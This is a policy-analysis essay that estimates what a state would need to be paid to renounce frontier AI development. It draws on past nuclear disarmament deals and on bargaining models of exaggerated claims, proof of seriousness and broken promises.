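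Kazakhstan also sold the United States uranium left over from a Soviet submarine project. The National Security Archive (2014) describes how an American team secretly packed and flew out 1,320 pounds (0.6 tons) of it. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Washington is believed to have paid tens of millions of dollars, though the amount is unconfirmed. At the price in the Russian contract, the uranium was worth only about $14 million. If the reports are right, the United States paid extra to keep others from getting it.

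### North Korea, Libya and Iran

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle the reactors and plant that could give it plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors less suited to making weapons, plus 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. An international consortium put the cost of the reactors at $4.6 billion, which by rough estimates was more than a fifth of North Korea's GDP. Volpe argues that the United States knew the regime's survival briefly depended on these energy imports.

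The consortium never finished the reactors. Oil deliveries stopped in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. By then the United States had spent about $400 million, mostly on oil. In return, the states that paid got a freeze of about eight years on one route to the bomb. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Libya gave up its uranium enrichment equipment in 2003 in return for relief from sanctions. It was still far from having a weapon, and there is no agreed figure for what the relief was worth. In 2011 the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in an uprising backed by NATO air strikes. North Korea's government then cited Libya as a warning against disarming.

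In a 2015 agreement, Iran also accepted nuclear restrictions in exchange for the lifting of sanctions, as Reuters' *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026) summarises. Iran kept its enrichment programme but agreed to limits on it for up to 15 years. The US Treasury estimated that Iran would gain the use of about $50 billion in frozen assets, roughly an eighth of its GDP. These assets already belonged to Iran, so the states that lifted sanctions gave up leverage rather than their own money. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions.

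The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. President Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a main reason, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026). An interim deal in June required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports.

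The plan also included a $300 billion reconstruction fund, according to AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026). That is well over half of Iran's yearly GDP, but it can't be treated as the price of Iran's nuclear concessions. The parties had agreed only to discuss the fund, which depended on a final settlement within 60 days, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). Much of the money would also repair war damage. The two sides were still negotiating in November, when Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an Al Arabiya report, suggested that they were close to capping enrichment at 3.67%, the same limit as in 2015.

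| State and year | What it gave up | What it received | Value in today's money | Share of GDP at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | Strategic and tactical warheads | Fuel, debt relief, aid and assurances that Russia later broke | $5.3 billion | 4.6% |
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | Up to 1,040 missile warheads and 40 bombers | Promises of aid and payment for uranium | $1.3 billion, without the uranium | 2.7% |
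| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, for about eight years | Oil but no reactors | $9 billion promised, under $1 billion delivered | Over 20% promised, 2% delivered |
| Libya, 2003 | Enrichment equipment | Relief from sanctions | No agreed figure | No agreed figure |
| Iran, 2015 | Part of its enrichment programme, for a limited time | Relief from sanctions until 2018 | $70 billion of its own assets | 12% |

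### States that stopped without payment

Most states that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons never signed a deal of this kind. Lodgaard (2011) reports in *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* that more than 20 states took some step towards nuclear weapons and then gave up or met an obstacle they couldn't overcome. Only four states outside the five that the NPT recognises have acquired the bomb and kept it.

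South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It destroyed all six before joining the NPT in 1991, and nobody paid it to do so. The war in neighbouring Angola was ending, and the white minority government wanted to end the country's isolation and was preparing to give up power. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s, partly because building a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces.

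The United States used threats against two of its partners. In 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials warned that the deal could damage the alliance and cost the country loans for power reactors. In 1988, the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a senior Taiwanese scientist gave the CIA evidence of weapons work.

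A state that stops under such pressure and receives nothing in return may still be giving up something valuable. In the earlier example, an ally's guarantee saved M $3 billion a year on defence. If the ally threatened to withdraw it, refusing to renounce would cost M $30 billion over ten years. M would then accept $20 billion to sign instead of $50 billion, although it would be giving up the same option.

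Argentina and Brazil persuaded each other to renounce nuclear weapons, and neither needed an outside payment. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Their choice resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

### The statistical evidence on rewards and threats

*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta, 2019) looks for patterns across all the states that have sought nuclear weapons. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Mehta combines statistics on when programmes ended with case studies of India, Iran and North Korea, based on interviews and archives. She finds that states are most likely to reverse course when others threaten sanctions and offer a reward that lets their leaders save face at home. The combination works best when military force remains a possibility. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly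 sums up the book's advice as making nuclear weapons harder to get and easier to surrender.

Ukraine fits much of this pattern, though nobody threatened it with force. In November 1993 its parliament attached 13 conditions to the treaty that would have removed the weapons. In December, Secretary of State Warren Christopher threatened to withhold over $300 million in aid. The Trilateral Statement followed in January, and in February parliament voted 260 to 3 to drop its conditions. Clinton also stopped in Kyiv on his way to Moscow, partly to recognise President Kravchuk's role, a reward that required almost nothing of the United States.

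The size of a reward that saves a leader's face may have little to do with what the country loses. If M's president needs a visible success worth $5 billion to get the agreement through parliament, that sum reflects the strength of the opposition, and M may be giving up far more or far less. Mehta's findings are therefore useful for choosing a mix of rewards and threats, but not for working out how much M should charge.

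The statistics also depend on which states governments chose to reward or threaten. Rewards would look more effective than they are if Washington offered them mainly to states that were already wavering, and threats would look less effective than they are if it kept the harshest ones for the most determined states.

Mattiacci and Jones use a different statistical model, in which a state can move back and forth between having no programme, pursuing weapons and owning them. They find that latent capability makes both pursuit and acquisition more likely. This finding supports subtracting the value of M's retained capability from its price.

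### Why the payments don't reveal a price

For a state that already has weapons,

smallest acceptable payment = value of the weapons − cost of keeping them − penalty for refusing.

If the weapons are worth $10 billion, keeping them costs $8 billion and the penalty is $1.5 billion, the state should accept $0.5 billion. If keeping them costs $12 billion, the result is −$3.5 billion, so the state would gain by disarming even if it received nothing. Any payment then depends on how well it bargains and how much the payer wants the deal. Ukraine may have been in this position, since Pifer concludes that the weapons offered it little or no real benefit for their cost. If so, the $2.4 billion it received would be a better measure of what Washington and Moscow were willing to pay than of what Ukraine needed.

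Looking only at completed deals is also misleading because it leaves out states that wanted more than they were offered. Suppose ten states have reservation prices of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of GDP, and a payer offers each state its exact price but never more than 4%. Four states accept, at an average of 2.5%, but the average price of all ten is 5.5%. The historical cases probably omit the highest prices in the same way, since India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted any offer to join the NPT without nuclear weapons.

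The deals also differ in what each state gave up. Ukraine handed over finished warheads, Libya gave up equipment that had not yet produced a warhead, and Iran accepted limits on a programme it kept. The payments are therefore not comparable, even as shares of GDP. M resembles Libya more than Ukraine, because M has no frontier developer and might never build one. However, Libya's deal is the only one without a usable figure.

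### How renouncing AI differs

A nuclear weapon earns no income, apart from the fuel value of its uranium. M's $50 billion base price is entirely economic, and ordinary defence benefits added only $12 billion to it, so even a perfect record of nuclear payments would help with only a small part of the estimate. M would get $92 billion if it received the same share of GDP as Ukraine's full package, but $14 billion if it received the same share as Ukraine's economic aid. An analyst could therefore support a price well above or well below $50 billion by choosing what counts as compensation.

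The chance of success also differs between nuclear weapons and frontier AI. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper on technology races, cites an estimate that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons. A bomb designed decades ago can still deter an enemy, so a slow programme can succeed. A frontier AI developer has to match rivals that keep improving, which is why M's chance is only 0.2.

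A failed AI programme may waste less than a failed nuclear one, however. Stafford and Trager point out that an almost finished bomb is worth little, whereas AI research brings benefits before it reaches its goal. If a failed attempt left M with computers and models worth $10 billion, M's base price would rise from $50 billion to about $53 billion.

Warheads are also easy to count, which let Ukraine trade them to Russia for fuel in stages. In the first stage, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads in return for fuel containing 100 tons of uranium. In March 1994, after Ukraine had sent 120 warheads and received no fuel, its defence minister threatened to reconsider the timetable. The fuel arrived within weeks. M would have no similar stock to hand over in batches. The nearest equivalent is to pay M for each year in which inspectors find no frontier programme, but M can't take back a year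 of restraint if the payment doesn't arrive.

The NPT is based on a broader exchange, in which states that give up the bomb get help with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager think this help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to accept the exchange. It could satisfy a state that mainly wanted electricity, because generating nuclear power doesn't require a weapon. It is still hard to keep civilian technology from being used for weapons, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Iran's 3.67% limit is intended to separate the two uses by capping the level of enrichment, much as AI treaties would cap training compute.

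A similar exchange for AI would let M use advanced models if it didn't build them. How well that would satisfy M depends on the gap between what suppliers share and what they keep. Good access could cover most of the $2 billion a year at stake in the commodity case. If AI transforms the economy and suppliers withhold their best systems, access to older models would replace little of the $300 billion a year that M loses.

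Stafford and Trager also argue that sharing technology can sustain a deal when cash can't. If the leader pays its rival every year, it has no reason to continue once the rival has fallen too far behind to resume the race. If it makes a single large payment, the rival can keep the money and continue racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the rival close enough to restart, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

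This helps a state near the frontier more than it helps M. In Stafford and Trager's model, when the rewards for winning and the benefits of ordinary AI progress are both high, the follower must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal, and M is too far behind. Sharing enough knowledge to bring M that close would also raise its chance of building frontier AI after leaving the agreement, so the payer would be strengthening the capability it was paying M to give up.

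## Bargaining over the price: exaggerated claims and broken promises

M's government knows more than the payer about its engineers, budget and intentions, and it can profit by misrepresenting them. With a 0.2 chance of success, M's price is $50 billion. If M convinces the payer that the chance is 0.3, it can ask for $84 billion. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that rational states can fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both, either because they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or because one of them can't commit to keeping the bargain. Both problems also affect a deal over frontier AI.

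M gains more by exaggerating its chance of success than by exaggerating its pride. Suppose again that the payer would give $3 billion for each percentage point that M's promise takes off the chance of another frontier developer. The payer's limit is $60 billion if it believes M's chance is 0.2. If M persuades it that the chance is 0.3, the limit rises to $90 billion and the payer would accept a price of $84 billion. If M claimed instead that national pride added $34 billion to its price, the payer's limit would stay at $60 billion and the deal would fail. An analyst should therefore be most suspicious of what M says about its chips, talent and determination, and should compare it with what M tells other audiences. For example, a government may describe a data centre to the payer as the start of a frontier programme after telling its own parliament that the computers are for hospitals.

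### Volpe on threats and assurances

Many states have talked up their nuclear ambitions in diplomacy. Volpe (2024), in *Playing With Proliferation*, notes that Saudi officials have threatened for over a decade to match Iran's nuclear programme but have taken few concrete steps to do so. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, suggested that his country might need its own nuclear weapons, but added that it would rely on American protection "for now". Three months later the United States agreed to set up a joint group to discuss nuclear planning, and South Korea recommitted itself to the NPT. Some people in Seoul thought Yoon had won very little.

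Volpe argues that this tactic works only if the other side believes both the state's threat to build a bomb if it gets nothing and its promise to stop if it gets what it wants. Plants that make weapons material make the threat more believable, because they are too expensive and dangerous for most bluffers. But they make the promise harder to believe, since a state that could finish a bomb within weeks has to dismantle more and accept closer inspection before anyone trusts it. A state's bargaining power is therefore greatest when it has just learned to make the material and has not yet produced much of it.

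South Korea couldn't yet make weapons material in the 1970s, so the United States could stop Seoul's nuclear weapons programme without granting the new security commitments Seoul wanted. North Korea was in a better bargaining position in 1994, when it could offer to freeze its plutonium programme at an early stage. By the late 2000s it had much more plutonium and was less willing to stop.

Domestic politics can also trap a government that has made its threat believable. Iran's leaders had presented the nuclear programme as a matter of national pride and given scientists and officers a stake in it. Some of the same people then campaigned against the 2015 agreement, and the Supreme Leader had to protect the negotiators. In his dissertation, Volpe adds that a programme gets harder to reverse as its staff gain experience and more institutions depend on its budget.

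The evidence for this pattern comes from only seven countries, some of which Volpe counts several times at different dates. He also leaves out states that developed the technology without using it to make demands. The pattern is plausible, but these cases can't show exactly how much capability gives a state the most bargaining power.

M has no frontier developer, so its position is closer to South Korea's in the 1970s. If it exaggerates its plans, the payer may restrict its chips instead of paying. If such controls cut M's chance of success to 4%, its option would be worth only $6 billion. M would then gain $34 billion if the payer believed the exaggeration and lose $44 billion if the payer imposed controls, so exaggerating is worth the risk only if the chance of controls is below about 44%.

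A large data centre and a capable team would make M's threat more believable, but if M had already finished a frontier model, its promise would be much less believable because it could keep a hidden copy. The range in which a state's threat and promise are both believable is probably narrower for AI than for nuclear weapons.

### Spaniel on steady concessions

William Spaniel's models showed that deals offering a state concessions for ending its nuclear programme can work, because the state can restart the programme if the concessions stop. He had set out to prove that such deals were hopeless after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept one in 2009, as he recalls in the acknowledgements to his 2019 book, *Bargaining over the Bomb*. He thought strong states had little reason to reward weak ones that had given up their source of power.

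As a simplified example, suppose a state could build a weapon for $40 billion, with success guaranteed, and then use it to extract an extra $3 billion a year from a rival. At a 5% discount rate, that income is worth $60 billion, so building the weapon would earn a profit of $20 billion. The rival can match that profit by paying the state $1 billion a year indefinitely, which leaves the rival $2 billion a year better off than if the state had built the weapon. The saving comes from not spending the $40 billion, which is equivalent to $2 billion a year at 5%.

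Neither side gains by cheating. If the rival stops paying, the state builds, and the rival loses $3 billion a year instead of $1 billion. If the state takes the money and builds anyway, it spends $40 billion to raise its income by $2 billion a year, and that extra income is worth exactly $40 billion.

The chapter *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) finds that the rival pays only when the incentive to build is moderate. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars and assumes that attacking the programme would cost the rival $80 billion.

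| Yearly gain from building | Total worth of the gain | What the rival does | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | Nothing, because building would lose money | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | Pays the state not to build | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | Threatens to attack, and the state doesn't build | 0 |

A state might not gain if building became cheaper, as Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) explains. If the weapon cost only $10 billion, the rival would have to pay $2.5 billion a year and save just $0.5 billion. A slight suspicion that the state was building in secret could then persuade the rival to threaten the state instead of paying. In a 2016 talk, also called *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel noted that a state can sometimes benefit by making its own nuclear option more expensive.

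According to the book's opening chapter, *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019), more than five times as many states could have developed nuclear weapons as have done so, and agreements explain the difference. That probably gives agreements too much credit, since most of the states that abandoned nuclear programmes did so without such an agreement.

The model also has a weakness that matters more for AI. As Spaniel warned in his talk, a rival will stop paying once the state can no longer build. Suppose the state in the example will lose its ability to build in four years. Four payments of $1 billion are worth only about $3.5 billion today, so the state would do better to build now and earn $20 billion. To prevent this, the rival would have to pay about $5.6 billion a year for the four years.

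A similar problem arises if the rival can't stop the programme now but will be able to later. Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, calls this a "window of opportunity" in which the state must build or lose its chance of concessions. Tightening chip controls could create such a window for M. M's ability to restart its programme will also weaken if the leaders keep advancing the frontier, so M shouldn't rely on small, steady payments unless the agreement freezes the frontier for everyone.

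### Serious and unserious claimants

A payer that can't tell serious states from bluffers may pay far too much. Suppose ten states claim to be planning frontier programmes. Three are serious and would each accept no less than $50 billion for restraint that is worth $80 billion to the payer. The other seven would each accept $1 billion for restraint worth $2 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

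| Offer | Payer's gain from the three | Payer's gain from the seven | Average per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to everyone | 90 | −336 | −24.6 |
| 1 to everyone | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 50 with proof, 1 without | 90 | 7 | 9.7 |

If the payer offers everyone $50 billion, it gains $30 billion from each serious state but loses $48 billion on each of the others. An offer of $1 billion makes a small profit on the others, but the serious states refuse it and carry on with frontier AI. The payer does best if it can demand proof that only a serious state can give. Without such proof, it should offer everyone the high price only if more than 62% of the claimants are serious.

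In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2010) study the same problem with "motivated" states, which want the bomb for its own sake, and "normal" ones, which don't. They assume that a normal state's restraint is worth nothing to the payer, so an offer is worthwhile only if the motivated state's price is no higher than the probability that the state is motivated multiplied by the harm a motivated state could do. In the example, that limit is 0.3 × $80 billion, or $24 billion, well below the $50 billion price.

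In Benson and Wen's model, a state can't get concessions by arming for certain. If it knew an offer was coming, it would save the cost of arming and collect the money anyway, but a payer that expected this would offer nothing. The payer makes concessions only when it can't predict whether the state has armed. Benson and Wen think this fits North Korea before its first nuclear test, when it alternately denied having weapons and claimed to have them. M may therefore stay vague about its plans even if clear evidence would support its case.

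### What could serve as proof

Spending money isn't enough to prove that a state is serious about frontier AI. An unserious state gets $1 billion if it is honest and $50 billion if it passes for a serious one, so it would spend up to $49 billion on the deception. Huawei's data centre at Horinger cost $6.4 billion, well below that, and a state that built a similar one to impress the payer could still use the computers afterwards.

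Expensive proof also raises the amount the payer must offer serious states. If proof costs each of them an extra $5 billion, the payer must offer $55 billion, and its average gain falls from $9.7 billion to $8.2 billion. The best proof is an action that costs a serious state little but that an unserious state can't take, however much it spends.

Chips show that a state has money and a supplier, but the state may have nobody who can use them well. A trained model is better evidence of skill, unless the state's engineers have only adapted an open-weight model and renamed it. Staff are the hardest to judge, because a government could hire well-known researchers for a year and let them go once it had signed the agreement.

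The payer could test skill directly by giving each claimant's engineers the same computers and three months to train a model from scratch, with inspectors present. A relabelled open model would not pass. But the test wouldn't show whether the state could get enough chips for a full attempt or would be willing to pay for one. It would also give the engineers useful practice.

Proof may also reveal too much. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that verifying limits on general-purpose AI models would probably require states to disclose their algorithms, training data and plans for using them. Those disclosures could expose military and commercial secrets. M wants to convince the payer that its programme is real, but the payer would also learn from the evidence which supplier to block if the talks failed. Inspectors from a third country could reduce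 this risk by reporting only whether M had passed.

No test would be perfect. If each unserious state had a 20% chance of passing, the payer's average gain would fall from $9.7 billion to $2.8 billion. Above about 26%, the payer would do better to offer every state $1 billion and accept that the serious ones would refuse.

### When payments create the threat

A payer that rewards capability gives states a reason to acquire it. Suppose two of the seven unserious states each spend $20 billion to become serious contenders and collect $50 billion. The payer now pays five states $50 billion each. It records an average gain of $15.5 billion per claimant, because it is buying restraint worth $80 billion from each of the five.

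But two of those programmes would not have existed without the scheme. The payer has spent $50 billion on each of those two states for restraint originally worth $2 billion. Once the analyst corrects for this, the average gain of $15.5 billion becomes a loss of $0.1 billion. Without the correction, the scheme would look most successful when it was leading states to start the programmes it then paid them to give up.

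Concessions to one state can also lead others to ask for the same. Before the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the United States had reportedly considered supporting uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia as part of a wider deal with Israel. Volpe warns that Saudi Arabia could later have used the enrichment plant to demand further concessions. South Korea, and perhaps Poland, might have asked for plants of their own.

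The payer could set a cut-off date and reward only capability that existed before it announced the scheme. A government that expected an announcement would still have a reason to build early, and a state that began serious development afterwards would have no reason to stop. Offering every member the same basic benefits, such as access to models, would help because a state wouldn't need to threaten anyone to get them. The payer could then reserve large sums for the few states where inspectors had confirmed earlier capability.

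### Why the payer might stop paying

M has its own reason to distrust the payer. After M signs, its engineers may leave and its chips will age, so the payer will have less to fear from breaking its promise. Fearon shows that a bargain can fail when one side must give up something that is also a source of its bargaining power. In one of his examples, Finland refused in 1939 to cede islands that the Soviet Union wanted, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

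Powell later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining can break down when power shifts far and fast enough. Suppose the payer can hand over at most $30 billion this year, and that after a year of restraint M could extract only another $5 billion. M expects $35 billion for giving up an option worth $50 billion, so it refuses, even if its restraint is worth $60 billion to the payer. If M's capability declined slowly enough that M could still extract $20 billion next year, a deal would be possible.

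A payer that continues to develop frontier AI will also become more powerful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war. The more immediate danger for M is that the payer will owe the most when it has the least reason to pay. The earlier contract tied to AI progress was worth $58 billion to M on average in year three, with $55 billion of that coming from the transformation case. If M expects a 10% chance of default in the large-premium case and an 80% chance in the transformation case, the contract is worth only about $14 billion.

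The effect on a simple promise is easy to calculate. If the payer will either pay in full or pay nothing,

promise required = price / (1 − chance of default).

If M expects a 50% chance of default, it needs a promise of $100 billion to receive its price of $50 billion on average. A payer that knows it will keep its word would have to spend twice M's price because M doesn't trust it.

Much smaller doubts can prevent a deal. If M's restraint is worth $60 billion to the payer, a 10% chance of default raises the required promise to $56 billion, which the payer can still accept. Once the chance exceeds one in six, M needs a promise of more than $60 billion. Raising the promise can also make default more likely, because the payer saves more by not paying. A payer that doesn't intend to pay can offer any sum, so an unusually generous offer isn't evidence of good faith.

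### Ways to make the promise believable

The next table shows how much each side could lose, in billions of dollars, if the other broke its word at the worst moment. The assumed price is $50 billion in every row except the last, where M keeps the ability to restart within a year and asks for only $17 billion.

| Arrangement | M's possible loss | Payer's possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| M gives up its option, then receives payment | 50 | 0 |
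| Full payment in advance | 0 | 50 |
| Ten stages, with payment after each | 5 | 0 |
| $40 billion held by a third party, the rest promised | 10 | 0 |
| M can resume, and receives payment later | 17 | 0 |

Payment in advance protects M but exposes the payer to cheating. If the payer sees a 50% chance that M will take the money and build anyway, it values M's promise at $30 billion instead of $60 billion and won't pay $50 billion. Volpe thinks large advance payments suit allies, who trust each other and have other reasons to cooperate. He also expects democracies to want their money early, because treaty ratification makes their own promises hard to reverse.

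Adversaries usually need a staged exchange, in which each side risks a little at a time. This works best when M can divide what it gives up into small parts. M could shut down chip clusters one by one, but if the third stage closed its main laboratory and the staff scattered, M might lose most of its bargaining power in return for only $15 billion. M should therefore keep the laboratory open until near the end, or ask for a larger payment when it closes.

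If the stages are years of restraint, M should ask for each year's payment at the start of that year. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, similarly thinks rewards work best when they continue over time, depend on good behaviour and leave both sides little incentive to break the agreement.

A third party could hold the money and release it once inspectors confirmed that M had complied. If the third party held $40 billion and the rest had a 50% chance of default, M would need a further promise of $20 billion to reach its price on average. The total of $60 billion is the most the payer would give, but it is less than the $100 billion M would need without the third party. The holder must be outside the payer's control, and the rules must state who decides whether M has complied. Otherwise the payer could block payment by alleging a violation.

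A third country could also guarantee the agreement by punishing whoever broke it. After 2002 the United States wanted China to play this role with North Korea, which depended on Chinese energy. But Volpe describes China's response to North Korea's 2006 nuclear test as tepid, so even a guarantor with plenty of leverage may not use it. M would have more trouble than Washington finding a guarantor, because few countries could punish the United States or China for failing to pay.

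The right to resume limits M's loss, but with a one-year restart M's promise is worth only $19 billion to the payer. If M sees a 50% chance that the payer will default, the payer must promise $34 billion, so there is still no deal. But M's ability to restart also gives the payer a reason to keep paying. If that lowers the chance of default to 10%, M needs a promise of only $18.9 billion, slightly less than the deal is worth to the payer.
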